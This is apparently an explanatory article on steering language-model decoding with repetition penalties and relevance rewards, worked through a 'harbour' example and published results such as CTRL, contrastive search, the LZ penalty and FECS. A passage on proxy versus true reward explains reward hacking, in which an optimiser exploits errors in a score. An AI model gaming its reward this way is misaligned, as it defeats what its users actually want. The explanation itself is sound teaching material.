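# Steering text generation with repetition penalties and relevance rewards, and how such rewards are gamed

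## What does it mean to steer a language model with rewards as it writes?

Reward-shaped decoding changes what a language model writes without retraining the model, which is called the base model. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and at every step it gives each possible next piece a probability. Decoding is the procedure that turns those probabilities into text. In reward-shaped decoding, a program adds its own scores during this procedure. It might subtract points for a word that has already appeared, add points for staying close to the user's question, or add a score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

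"Steering a language model with rewards as it writes" describes a family of methods rather than one algorithm. Some similar names refer to single methods. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses "Reward Guided Decoding" for a recommender-system technique in which a small scoring component attached to the generator adjusts the search for items to recommend. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses "reward shaping" more narrowly, for altering the rewards and then using them to train the network that guides decoding.

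### Tokens, logits and the softmax

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the base model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits s(v) into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where the sum runs over all tokens u.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds relative to every other token by e, about 2.72.

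*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates decoding with three tokens that score 3, 2 and 0. Suppose a model has written "The storm damaged the harbour, and repairs to the", and only three tokens can follow: "harbour" with logit 3, "pier" with logit 2 and "piano" with logit 0. The exponentials of the logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. "Harbour" repeats a word, "pier" continues the subject with a new word, and "piano" changes the subject.

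### From probabilities to text

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in this example it always writes "harbour". The resulting text may not be the most probable one overall. Beam search keeps several unfinished texts at once and extends all of them. If it keeps two, it retains both "harbour" and "pier". Suppose the most probable token after "harbour" has a probability of only 0.3, because the word could open many phrases (harbour wall, harbour office), while "began" follows "pier" with probability 0.9. The best continuation starting with "harbour" then has probability 0.705 × 0.3 = 0.21, and "pier began" has probability 0.259 × 0.9 = 0.23. Beam search therefore ranks "pier began" first, which greedy decoding misses because it has already chosen "harbour".

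Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so it picks "harbour" about seven times in ten and "piano" about once in 28. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens, by dividing all logits by a number before the softmax. At temperature 0.5 the three probabilities become 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Xiao and Zhu (2026) write in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that sampling is now more common than beam search for open-ended writing because its output is more varied.

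### Loops and drift

Choosing text for its high probability can make a language model repeat itself. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model of that year, mostly as continuations of the openings of web documents. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with the same phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.66% of cases and beam search with 16 candidates in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human text. Wider beams looped less, but largely because they produced shorter texts.

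Beam search produced repetitive text that was far more probable under the model than human writing. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing at each step, so low values mean predictable text. It was 1.48 for beam search and 12.38 for human writing. This suggests that the repetition did not arise because the search missed better passages with higher probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues also found that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability of the next one. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so good prose is never the most predictable prose.

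Plain sampling almost never looped (0.22%), but its perplexity was 22.73 and its output drifted off topic. Given an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling moved on to cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Sampling drifted because the tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. In the harbour example, "piano" has a 3.5% chance at one step. If every step carried the same risk, a text of 20 tokens would have a 51% chance of leaving its subject at least once, and every later token would build on the mistake.

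As a remedy, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, "harbour" and "pier" suffice (together 0.965), so "piano" is dropped and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. In their tests, this brought both perplexity (13.13) and looping (0.36%) close to the values for human text. Nucleus sampling still doesn't measure meaning, and for future work they suggested a "more semantic utility function" to guide decoding. A relevance reward is an attempt at one. It raises the score of candidates close in meaning to the prompt or topic, to keep the text from drifting. A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens or phrases that have already appeared, to prevent loops.

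The looping seen in GPT-2 has returned in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open models on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 units of text (a 30-gram) occurred at least 20 times. At low temperature, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models looped little. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems to provoke loops. The worst open model looped on 62% of them. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial models from 2025, looped on about 5% in their thinking modes and not at all on a standard contest set. How often a model loops depends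 heavily on the task. Pipis and colleagues found that smaller models in a family looped more, but Duan and colleagues found no significant correlation between looping and model size. Both teams found that a higher temperature reduces looping but doesn't eliminate it.

Researchers disagree about what causes repetition. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued that the training objective leaves repeats and frequent words with too much probability. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found a strong correlation, across five datasets, between repetition in the training text and repetition in the output. Pipis and colleagues point to errors in what a model learned. One small model looped in 30% of its responses, although the larger model it learned from looped in only 4%. A penalty during decoding acts on the repetition without removing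 any of these causes.

### The tilting rule

Most of the methods in this family rest on one rule. Let r(v) be the reward for token v and w the weight, which sets how strongly the reward counts against the model's own probabilities. The new probability q(v) is proportional to the old one times an exponential:

q(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(w × r(v)).

Dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is exponential tilting, and in practice it means adding w × r(v) to the token's logit before the softmax. Take the simplest possible repetition penalty, a reward of −1 for "harbour" and 0 for the other two tokens:

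| Token | Reward | Base model | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour | −1 | 0.705 | 0.468 | 0.107 |
| pier | 0 | 0.259 | 0.468 | 0.787 |
| piano | 0 | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.107 |

At weight 1 the penalty exactly cancels the one-point lead of "harbour" over "pier". At weight 3 "pier" dominates, as intended, but the probability of "piano" also triples, from 0.035 to 0.107, although its reward never changed. Probability taken from one token goes to all the others in proportion to what they had, so a penalty against loops can make the text drift off topic. Adding a relevance reward of +1 for both "harbour" and "pier", at the same weight of 3, would reduce "piano" to 0.006.

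How far has the penalty moved the model? The usual measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler):

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. At weight 1 the terms for the three tokens are −0.19, 0.28 and 0.04, and the divergence is 0.12. At weight 3 they are −0.20, 0.87 and 0.12, and the divergence is 0.79. The average reward rises from −0.705 without steering to −0.468 at weight 1 and −0.107 at weight 3. The first 0.12 of divergence thus raises the reward by 0.24, while the next 0.67 raises it by only 0.36. The average divergences of the individual steps add up over a whole text, so even weak steering at every token can make a long response very different from anything the base model would have written.

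KL divergence also explains why the rule has an exponential in it. Ji, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex*, treat decoding as a trade-off: find the distribution q that maximises the average score minus λ times KL(q‖p), where λ is the price of moving away from p. With a reward as the score, the best q must satisfy

r(v) − λ × (ln(q(v)/p(v)) + 1) = the same constant for every token.

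If the left side were higher for one token than for another, moving a little probability to the first would improve the result. Solving for q(v) gives p(v) × exp(r(v)/λ), up to normalisation, which is the tilting rule with w = 1/λ. In that paper the score is the model's own logit, so the KL version only sharpens the distribution, as a lower temperature would. Using an outside reward instead can change the order of the tokens. In both cases, no other distribution at the same KL divergence from the base model has a higher average score.

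### Where a reward can act

The harbour penalty acts on one token at a time. In their survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) separate token-level methods, which generally need access to the model's logits or probabilities, from methods that work on partial or full texts and often don't need that access. The choice determines how much text the reward can take into account. A token-level score must rate "harbour" before the next word shows whether the phrase is "harbour wall", a new thing worth mentioning. A score on partial texts can be computed after the phrase is complete, and a search can then drop the weaker beginnings and extend the better ones. A score on the finished response covers the whole text, but it can only be used to choose among complete texts, as in best-of-n, where a program samples many responses and returns the one with the highest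 score.

Xiao and Zhu write the goal of decoding with penalties as finding the text that maximizes log-probability minus λ × penalty, where λ is now the weight on the penalty. The penalty can count repeated phrases, or measure excess length or departure from a required style. A greedy decoder can apply the formula at each step, and a sampler can use it to rank its candidates.

### Proxy and true reward

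Every such score stands in for a quality that someone wants. That quality is the true reward, and the number that the program computes and maximises is the proxy reward. Welleck and colleagues begin their survey with the "acceptability" of an output to its user, which in practice nobody knows how to measure. They define a reward function as a proxy for acceptability and a learned scoring model as a proxy for that reward function, so the learned model is two steps removed from what the user wants.

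A call centre manager who wants customers' problems solved might pay staff for short calls. At first, the staff drop the small talk and look things up faster, and customers are happier. As the bonus grows, the staff run out of harmless ways to save time, so they begin to rush people and then to hang up on the difficult ones. Calls get even shorter, but fewer problems get solved. Here short calls are the proxy reward, and solved problems are the true reward. Over-optimisation means pushing the proxy past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Hanging up is reward hacking, because it exploits an error in the measure to gain proxy reward at the expense of what the manager wanted.

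A decoder can do the same without any bad intent, because any search for high scores also finds texts that the score overrates. A count of repeated words has errors in both directions. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning models often start repeating ideas well before they repeat themselves word for word, and a count of exact repeats misses that earlier stage. In the harbour example, the penalty gives "pier" and "piano" the same perfect score.

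## How do repetition penalties work, and what do they damage?

The penalty in the harbour example subtracted one from the logit of a single repeated word. Penalties used in practice differ in what they count as a repeat and how heavily they penalize each one. These choices determine which loops a penalty can break and which necessary repetitions it damages.

### Dividing the logit

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, introduced the best-known version together with a language model of 1.63 billion parameters built at Salesforce. They wanted greedy decoding without its loops. Asked for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne and Sydney, so sampling will sometimes return a wrong city. Greedy decoding gets the city right but tends to repeat itself in longer texts. Keskar and colleagues therefore kept decoding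 close to greedy and divided the logit x of every token already generated by a factor θ:

new logit = x / θ.

"CTRL: A Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation" reports that a penalty factor θ of about 1.2 gave a good balance between truthful text and lack of repetition, but that the approach works only if the model has learned a sufficiently reliable distribution. This condition matters because the penalty contains no information about what should replace the repeated token, so the replacement is whatever the model ranks next.

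Because the penalty divides logits, two models with identical probabilities can respond very differently to the same factor. With a factor of 1.2, a logit of 4 falls by 0.67 to 3.33, which roughly halves the token's odds against every token that has not appeared. Adding 10 to every logit in the vocabulary leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but the same token's logit is now 14. The penalty lowers it by 2.33 to 11.67, which cuts the token's odds to about a tenth of their unpenalized value.

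Negative logits cause a worse problem. The formula that Keskar and colleagues published divides every repeated token's logit by the penalty factor, whatever the logit's sign. Dividing −4 by 1.2 gives −3.33, which is higher, so the "penalty" almost doubles the odds of the repeated token. To lower a negative logit, a program has to multiply it by the factor, which turns −4 into −4.8. Even then, the size of the penalty depends on the logit's distance from an arbitrary zero point, and a token with a logit of exactly 0 gets no penalty. Applying the factor to log-probabilities would avoid this, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the log-probabilities unchanged.

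### Subtracting points and forbidding phrases

The simpler alternative is to subtract. *MAGA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, gives formulas for two common forms. At temperature 1 they amount to:

- **Presence penalty:** new logit = x − α, if the token has appeared at all.
- **Frequency penalty:** new logit = x − β × n, where n is the number of times it has appeared.

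Both penalties follow the tilting rule, with a reward of −1 or −n, so adding a constant to every logit makes no difference. A presence penalty with α = 1 is the same as the harbour penalty at weight 1. Penalties with similar names can have different formulas, though. *RAID* (2024), another detection benchmark, reported in May 2024 that the model provider Cohere had been asked to document its presence penalty but had sent nothing.

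A frequency penalty grows each time a token appears. With β = 0.3, a token that has appeared ten times loses 3 points, which cuts its odds to 5% of what they were. A full stop commonly appears a hundred times in a text of a few thousand tokens, and by then it loses 30 points and has practically no chance of being chosen.

Blocking n-grams (runs of n tokens) is the most drastic option. At each step, the program finds every token that would complete a run of n tokens already in the text and sets its logit to minus infinity. In the harbour sentence, "the harbour" has occurred before, so blocking runs of two makes "harbour" impossible. Blocking runs of three would still allow it, because "to the harbour" is new. Commas and articles can still recur, because the block applies to runs rather than single words. But a blocked token can't be chosen, however high the model's original logit for it was.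 For example, once "New York City" has appeared in a text, blocking runs of three prevents the name from appearing again.

### Penalising familiar continuations

Frustratingly Simple Decoding turns the block into a matter of degree. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation*, build a second, very crude language model from the text written so far. This "anti-language-model" predicts that whatever followed a phrase before will follow it again. The decoder takes the few most probable tokens under the real model (six in their tests) and picks the one with the highest

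score(v) = p(v) − α × a(v),

where p is the real model's probability and a is the anti-model's. The anti-model counts runs of three, two and one tokens. The longest run that matches gets 90% of the weight, the next match gets 90% of the rest, and single-word frequency takes what remains.

In the harbour sentence, "to the" has no earlier continuation, but lower-case "the" has one, "harbour", which contributes 0.9. "Harbour" is also one of the ten tokens so far (counting the comma), which contributes 0.1 × 0.1. The anti-model's probability is therefore 0.91. At the recommended α of 3, "harbour" scores 0.705 − 2.73, about −2, while "pier" stays at 0.259 and is chosen. If "harbour" had appeared earlier but never after "the", its penalty would have been only 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and it would have been chosen with a score of 0.405. The method therefore penalises reusing a word much less than reusing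 a phrase.

The default setting nearly bans repeated phrases. If a token has followed its context every time so far, such as a surname after a first name, its penalty is at least 2.7, while its probability can't exceed 1. The decoder will repeat the token only if every other candidate scores even worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that named entities may need no penalty at all, but leave the matter to future work.

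Their tests show that a stronger penalty makes text more diverse but, past a point, less like human text. They measured diversity by multiplying the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token runs, so text with no repeated runs scores 1. They also used MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human texts. When GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, continued news articles, diversity rose from 0.62 at α = 1 to 0.93 at α = 3 and 0.95 at α = 4. Human text scored 0.92, and diversity above that level is a sign that the penalty is too strong. MAUVE peaked at 0.94 for α = 2 and fell to 0.89 for α = 4. In blind comparisons on 300 prompts, annotators chose the method's text 1.26 times as often as text from nucleus sampling.

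### Penalising similar hidden states

Counting tokens misses a text that repeats itself in different words. Contrastive search, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2022, compares the model's hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes internally for a token in its context. Tokens that play similar roles tend to have hidden states pointing in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between two of them measures this similarity. The decoder picks, from a few top candidates, the token with the highest

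score(v) = (1 − α) × p(v) − α × (highest cosine similarity between v and any earlier token).

If α is 0.5 and the similarities are 0.95 for "harbour" and 0.4 for "pier", the scores are −0.12 and −0.07, so the method picks "pier". This works only if the hidden states are spread out in many directions, a property called isotropy. If they all point roughly the same way, the similarities might be 0.99 and 0.97. Every candidate then gets almost the same penalty, so the penalty barely affects the ranking. "Harbour" scores −0.14 and "pier" −0.36, and the method picks "harbour", as greedy decoding would.

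Yang and colleagues observed such a collapse when they used contrastive search with GPT-2 Medium. Its diversity scores on three kinds of English text were between 0.01 and 0.03, which means almost pure repetition, while the larger GPT-2 XL scored 0.86 to 0.93. They attribute the collapse to poorly spread hidden states. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0.07 in Chinese and 0.20 in German, where human text scored 0.75 and 0.93. Their method stayed close to human diversity in all these cases.

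Contrastive search can also penalise words that haven't appeared yet if their hidden states resemble those of earlier words. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the prompt is about the musician Wyclef Jean considering a run for president of Haiti. Contrastive search moved on to a cancelled concert, while their method continued with his candidacy. Yang and colleagues suggest that an excessive penalty caused the drift, though one example isn't enough to establish that. A later method, FECS, adds a relevance term to contrastive search.

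### Self-reinforcement, forgetting and early endings

Penalties have to work against a tendency that gets stronger as a loop continues. *Penalty Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and Wang, 2023) counted how often GPT-2 XL repeated a token with a higher probability than at its previous appearance. Under greedy decoding, this happened for 44% of all tokens and 38% of four-token runs. Nucleus sampling reduced the figures to 18% and 2%.

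A very small amount of repetitive training data may be enough to make a model repeat itself. Pipis and colleagues trained small models to find paths through artificial graphs and replaced one training example in a thousand with an endless loop. The models behaved almost normally at the start of a text, but once they began to loop, the probability of another repetition climbed towards 1. Real training data contains some pages that repeat the same text many times, and a model can learn from them that text that has repeated will keep repeating.

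A stronger penalty causes its own problems if it never expires. As the text grows, more of the vocabulary is penalized, and the decoder has to go further down the model's ranking to find an unused word. Zhu and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to tokens within a recent window. In their tests, very small windows produced poor text because loops could restart once the window had passed, and very large windows could also lower quality. They settled on a penalty factor of 1.5 and a window of 100 tokens.

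Repetition penalties can also cut a text short. A language model ends its text by producing a special end marker, which the penalty never lowers because the marker has not appeared before. Each time the penalty takes probability away from used tokens, the end marker gets a share of it and may eventually become the most likely token. Zhu and colleagues counter this with a length penalty on the end marker. Their printed formula multiplies the marker's logit by 1.5 and by the number of tokens still missing from a target length. This formula has the same sign problem described earlier. With 100 tokens missing, a logit of −2 becomes −300, but a logit of 2 becomes 300 and ends the text at once.

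They tested the combination on 1,000 openings of web documents, with continuations of up to 128 tokens:

| Method | Diversity (%) | MAUVE (%) | Coherence | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 20.1 | 27.0 | not given | 94.3 |
| Repetition penalty alone | 99.5 | 81.3 | −2.15 | 86.0 |
| Penalty Decoding | 98.7 | 95.4 | −2.15 | 94.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 91.8 | 94.5 | −2.13 | 92.0 |
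| Contrastive search | 91.3 | 92.5 | −1.38 | 86.6 |

Coherence here is the average log-probability that another language model gives to each token of the continuation, so higher values mean the text follows more naturally from its opening. The repetition penalty removed nearly all repeated phrases, but it made the texts shorter and less like human writing. The window and the length penalty fixed most of this, but coherence stayed at the level of random sampling. Penalty Decoding is also a much larger intervention than its name suggests, since it replaced the model's most probable token at 44% of all steps.

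Two language experts compared 50 samples and preferred Penalty Decoding to each of five other decoding methods in 64% to 76% of cases. A language model judging 200 samples preferred it to three of those methods by about 55 to 45, but slightly favoured the other two, contrastive search and top-k sampling (which draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens). Because the evaluation used so few samples and a single old model, the safest conclusion is that the two additions improve on a repetition penalty alone.

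### Penalising what compresses well

*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) measures repetition using LZ77, a file compression method from 1977. LZ77 replaces a stretch of data that has occurred recently with a pointer, which specifies how far back to go and how many symbols to copy. A pointer takes fewer bits than the stretch it replaces, so looping text compresses to very little. At each step, the decoder calculates how many bits each candidate token would add to the compressed text, multiplies that number by a strength α, and adds the result to the token's logit. This gives new material a bonus but gives none to a token that continues a loop.

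Each token's bonus is its bit count multiplied by the strength used, 0.15. A token that has not occurred in the last 512 tokens counts for log₂ of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about 17 bits, or a bonus of about 2.5. A token that occurred δ places ago but doesn't extend a repeated phrase counts for log₂ δ bits, which is 3.3 bits at a distance of 10 (a bonus of about 0.5) and 6.6 bits at a distance of 100 (about 1.0). A token that extends a repeated phrase counts for between −1 and 0 bits, so its bonus is between −0.15 and 0.

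The largest possible gap between a new token and one that continues a loop is therefore about 2.7 points, or a factor of 15 in the odds. Almost all of that gap already applies when a repeated phrase grows from one token to two, so the second half of a familiar name is penalized nearly as much as the hundredth round of a loop. The upper limit protects the name, because a surname usually has such a high probability after the first name that losing 2.7 points doesn't change the outcome. For the same reason, the penalty can't break a loop once the repeated tokens have become that probable. It presumably works by diverting the text early, when the probabilities still look fairly normal.

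Ginart and colleagues tested the penalty on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on its output). The models answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and problems from a school mathematics contest (AIME), with up to 24,000 tokens per answer. The team averaged scores over five runs, varied the temperature from 0 to 1, and compared the new penalty with a range of settings for the repetition and frequency penalties. They counted a response as looping if GPT-4o judged it to be looping and a search found a passage repeated at least 20 times.

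The frequency penalty failed badly even at low settings. In one answer with a penalty of 0.3, the model repeated a token until its penalty grew too large, then chose another token and repeated that one. The repetition penalty did better, but looping rates still reached about 4% at low temperatures. With the LZ penalty, looping fell to effectively zero and benchmark scores did not drop, even under greedy decoding. Computing the LZ penalty slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03%.

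These results are strong, but they come from the team that designed the method, which tested it on two models and two benchmarks. The range of usable strengths also looks narrow, since 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high. Ginart and colleagues expect trouble when a user asks for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times.

### Measured damage and plausible damage

The clearest measured damage is the breakdown of long texts under a frequency penalty. Ginart and colleagues attribute this to length, because over thousands of tokens the penalty effectively bans common tokens that every text needs. They add that a repetition penalty set too high has a similar effect on spaces and full stops. Measurements also support the claim that penalties can make texts end early. In a separate test by Zhu and colleagues, removing the length penalty shortened the average text from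 102 to 89 tokens and lowered MAUVE from 96 to 93. Part of the drop in MAUVE may be due to length alone, because the score is sensitive to it. Zhu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested different penalties, and both groups found that the text resembled human writing less at high strengths.

The formulas imply damage to facts, names, code and numbers, though none of these studies measured it separately. Keskar and colleagues designed their penalty to protect truthful answers, but it can produce a false one when the correct word has already appeared. Suppose a model is about to name Australia's capital in a text that has already mentioned Canberra once, and "Canberra" has a logit of 4 and "Melbourne" 3.5. A penalty factor of 1.2 lowers "Canberra" to 3.33, so a greedy decoder picks "Melbourne".

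A variable in a computer program must keep the same name throughout, so a synonym that would improve an essay stops the program from running. A frequency penalty can also corrupt numbers, because some digits appear more often than others. If "0" has appeared 20 more times than "7", a penalty of 0.3 lowers its score by 6 points relative to "7". When "0" is the correct digit, it then remains more likely than "7" only if its original probability was at least 400 times as high. How often such errors happen depends on how predictable the text is, and names, code and copied numbers are often highly predictable. The contest problems in the LZ tests are full of repeated symbols and digits, yet the scores held up. This supports using a mild penalty with an upper limit, but it doesn't show that stronger penalties are safe.

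### Cause or symptom?

The cause of a loop determines whether a penalty can do more than hide it. Pipis and colleagues identified two causes of looping in their graph task, and a penalty should affect them very differently.

In the first case, the model can't identify the next useful step. It is at a junction with five exits, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker takes the correct exit with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't distinguish the exits spreads the 0.7 evenly, giving each exit 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most probable move, so greedy decoding tends to choose it repeatedly. The trained model reached the goal in only 5% of cases, although guessing an exit would have succeeded in 20%. A penalty on going back would force the model out of the junction, but through a more or less random exit.

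In the second mechanism, the training examples show exits chosen at random and a return to the start after each wrong one. The model learns this almost perfectly, but its small errors persist from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding keeps selecting the same one or two paths. It succeeded in 44% of cases. Adding a little randomness to decoding raised this to about 99%, and changing the training examples to make exits already tried slightly less likely raised greedy decoding to 100%. Pipis and colleagues point out that repetition penalties serve a related goal during decoding. Here a penalty might really solve the problem, because any push towards something new helps.

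Real reasoning models show signs of both. A model with 1.5 billion parameters looped on 51% of hard contest problems and 13% of easy ones, which fits the idea that it circles when it can't find the next step. In one case, Pipis and colleagues took its text from just before the final loop and had the larger model that had taught it continue, also greedily. The larger model made substantial progress without looping, so the text didn't make looping unavoidable. The small model lacked the next idea, which a penalty can't supply. The researchers ran all their tests without repetition penalties, so they didn't check this directly, but they found the same limit for temperature. In a version of the junction task whose training examples also explored wrong exits, a temperature of 1 reduced the circling, but the model still needed 67 steps on average, while a perfect learner needs 25.

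A penalty may also just change the form of the loop. Under the frequency penalty in the LZ tests, the model repeated one token, then switched to repeating another. A model stuck on an idea can also avoid any penalty on exact repeats by rephrasing the idea, which is harder to notice. A lower looping rate is therefore weak evidence on its own that the model has made progress. Accuracy and the length of the working are better tests. Training that corrects the underlying errors, sometimes with a repetition penalty as one of its rewards, can change the model's token probabilities, whereas a penalty during decoding has to override them at every step.

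## How does a decoder reward relevance and penalise repetition at once?

A text about a harbour usually needs the word "harbour" more than once. The words that tie a text to its subject are also the most likely to recur, so a relevance reward often raises the score of the same token that a repetition penalty lowers. If a decoder uses both, their weights and scales determine which one prevails. Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search (FECS) gives them equal weights and measures both on the same scale. Adaptive Semantic-Aware Typicality Sampling (ASTS) adds up several terms whose sizes differ so much that some barely affect the total.

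### A reward for resembling the source

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search*, set out to reduce hallucination, which here means statements that the source text doesn't support. They worked on tasks where the output must stick to a given text, such as summarising an article. Their starting point was contrastive search, which penalises a candidate token if its hidden state resembles that of an earlier one. FECS adds a reward for resembling the source. From the k most probable tokens, the decoder picks the one with the highest

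score(v) = (1 − α − β) × p(v) − α × (highest similarity between v and any token written so far) + β × (highest similarity between v and any source token).

Both similarities are cosines between hidden states from the model's last layer. For FECS, Chen and colleagues set k to 4 and both α and β to 0.3, without tuning them. For contrastive search, they used the same k and set α to 0.6. The model's own probability therefore has a weight of 0.4 in both methods, and FECS moves half of the penalty's weight to the reward.

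With equal weights, the two similarity terms combine into 0.3 × (similarity to the source − similarity to the output). A source word that hasn't appeared in the output yet gets a bonus, while a repeated word that isn't in the source gets a penalty. If a source word has already appeared in the output, the two terms roughly cancel, so its score depends almost entirely on its probability.

Suppose the harbour sentence opens a summary of an article that mentions the harbour throughout but never a pier. Let "harbour" have a similarity of 0.95 to both the output and the source, and "pier" a similarity of 0.4 to the output and 0.6 to the source. Contrastive search at α = 0.6 scores "harbour" at −0.29 and "pier" at −0.14, so it picks "pier". FECS scores them at 0.28 and 0.16, so it picks "harbour".

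### The Upton Park case

One news article in the tests reported that West Ham, a London football club, was considering a deal for DeShane Beckford, a forward who had trained with its academy. In the summary from contrastive search, he had impressed on trial "at Upton Park", a name the article doesn't support, whereas FECS repeated "West Ham". Chen and colleagues note that the contrastive search summary had already used the correct name, and that the repetition penalty can increase hallucination in such cases.

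An unsupported claim can still be true. Upton Park was the everyday name of West Ham's ground at the time, so the decoder had replaced the club with something closely associated with it. The article doesn't establish whether the trial took place there, but a reader of the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

The weights make such swaps likely. At α = 0.6, a repeated token with a similarity of 0.95 loses 0.57, while its probability can add at most 0.4, so its score is at most −0.17. Any of the other three candidates beats it if that candidate's similarity to the earlier tokens is below 0.28, however improbable the candidate is. In FECS, the reward offsets the penalty for a name that also occurs in the source, so a name with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.36.

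### Gains in summaries, losses in dialogue

Chen and colleagues tested the method on summarising CNN and Daily Mail articles, using open OPT models of three sizes. They also tested it on dialogue, using the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which had to answer a user with the help of a short Wikipedia passage.

They measured faithfulness with two automatic scores based on question answering, FEQA for summaries and Q² for dialogue. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes how FEQA works. The program masks an entity in a summary sentence, such as a name, and generates a question whose answer is that entity. A second model answers the question from the article, and the program compares that answer with the masked entity. Diversity is the previous section's measure of distinct token runs, multiplied by 100.

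| Task and model size | Faithfulness, contrastive search | Faithfulness, FECS | Diversity, contrastive search | Diversity, FECS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.3 billion | 32.73 | 39.87 | 89.76 | 85.31 |
| Summaries, 2.7 billion | 38.38 | 45.75 | 92.95 | 92.76 |
| Summaries, 6.7 billion | 40.75 | 52.01 | 94.21 | 93.18 |
| Dialogue, 1.3 billion | 25.42 | 32.08 | 86.83 | 56.47 |
| Dialogue, 2.7 billion | 27.52 | 45.10 | 93.23 | 82.80 |
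| Dialogue, 6 billion | 14.13 | 23.12 | 99.05 | 95.80 |

With the largest summarisation model, FECS gained 11 points of faithfulness and lost one point of diversity. Part of the faithfulness gain could come from halving the penalty rather than adding the reward. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran contrastive search with weaker penalties. At α = 0.4, faithfulness was 41.12 and diversity 90.13. With no penalty, which is greedy decoding, the figures were 42.46 and 83.57. Only the ratio between the weights affects which token is chosen, and by that measure FECS penalises repetition about as strongly as contrastive search at α = 0.43. The run at 0.4 is therefore the fairest comparison, and FECS beats it by 10.9 points of faithfulness and 3 points of diversity, so most of the faithfulness gain clearly comes from the reward. The reward may also help prevent loops, since news articles rarely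 repeat whole phrases and a summary that follows one closely won't either.

In dialogue, adding the reward cut the smallest model's diversity by 35% and raised the share of repeated four-token runs from 3.5% to 17%. This may be because the reward and penalty have equal weights. A short passage contains few words, and once a reply has used them, the reward cancels the penalty on using them again. The decoder then relies on the model's probabilities, as greedy decoding does, and greedy decoding with this model scored only 9 for diversity. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model with 6 billion parameters also repeated itself heavily under greedy decoding, with a diversity score of 17, yet its diversity stayed at 95.80 with FECS. Differences in how the models' hidden states are spread out may also contribute, as they do in contrastive search.

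Relative gains make the dialogue results look better than they are. For the largest dialogue model, Chen and colleagues report a 64% improvement in faithfulness, but the score started very low and reached 23.12, below the smallest model's score with FECS. With the smallest model, beam search was more faithful than FECS (36.10), although its diversity was only 20.

Three graduate students also compared summaries from FECS and contrastive search for 60 articles, 20 for each model size, and voted for the summary that was more faithful to its article. FECS received more than 60% of the votes, over twice as many as contrastive search. Agreement among the students was moderate, at 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They were told to choose the more complete summary if the article supported everything in both, so the votes partly reflect completeness. The students didn't compare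 FECS with greedy decoding, which had a higher FEQA score than contrastive search at the largest model size.

FECS is also slower than greedy decoding because it has to append each candidate to the text and run the model on the result to obtain the candidate's hidden state. For the largest model, a summary took 8.2 seconds on average with FECS, 6.5 with contrastive search and 2.4 with greedy decoding.

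### How much of the gain is copying?

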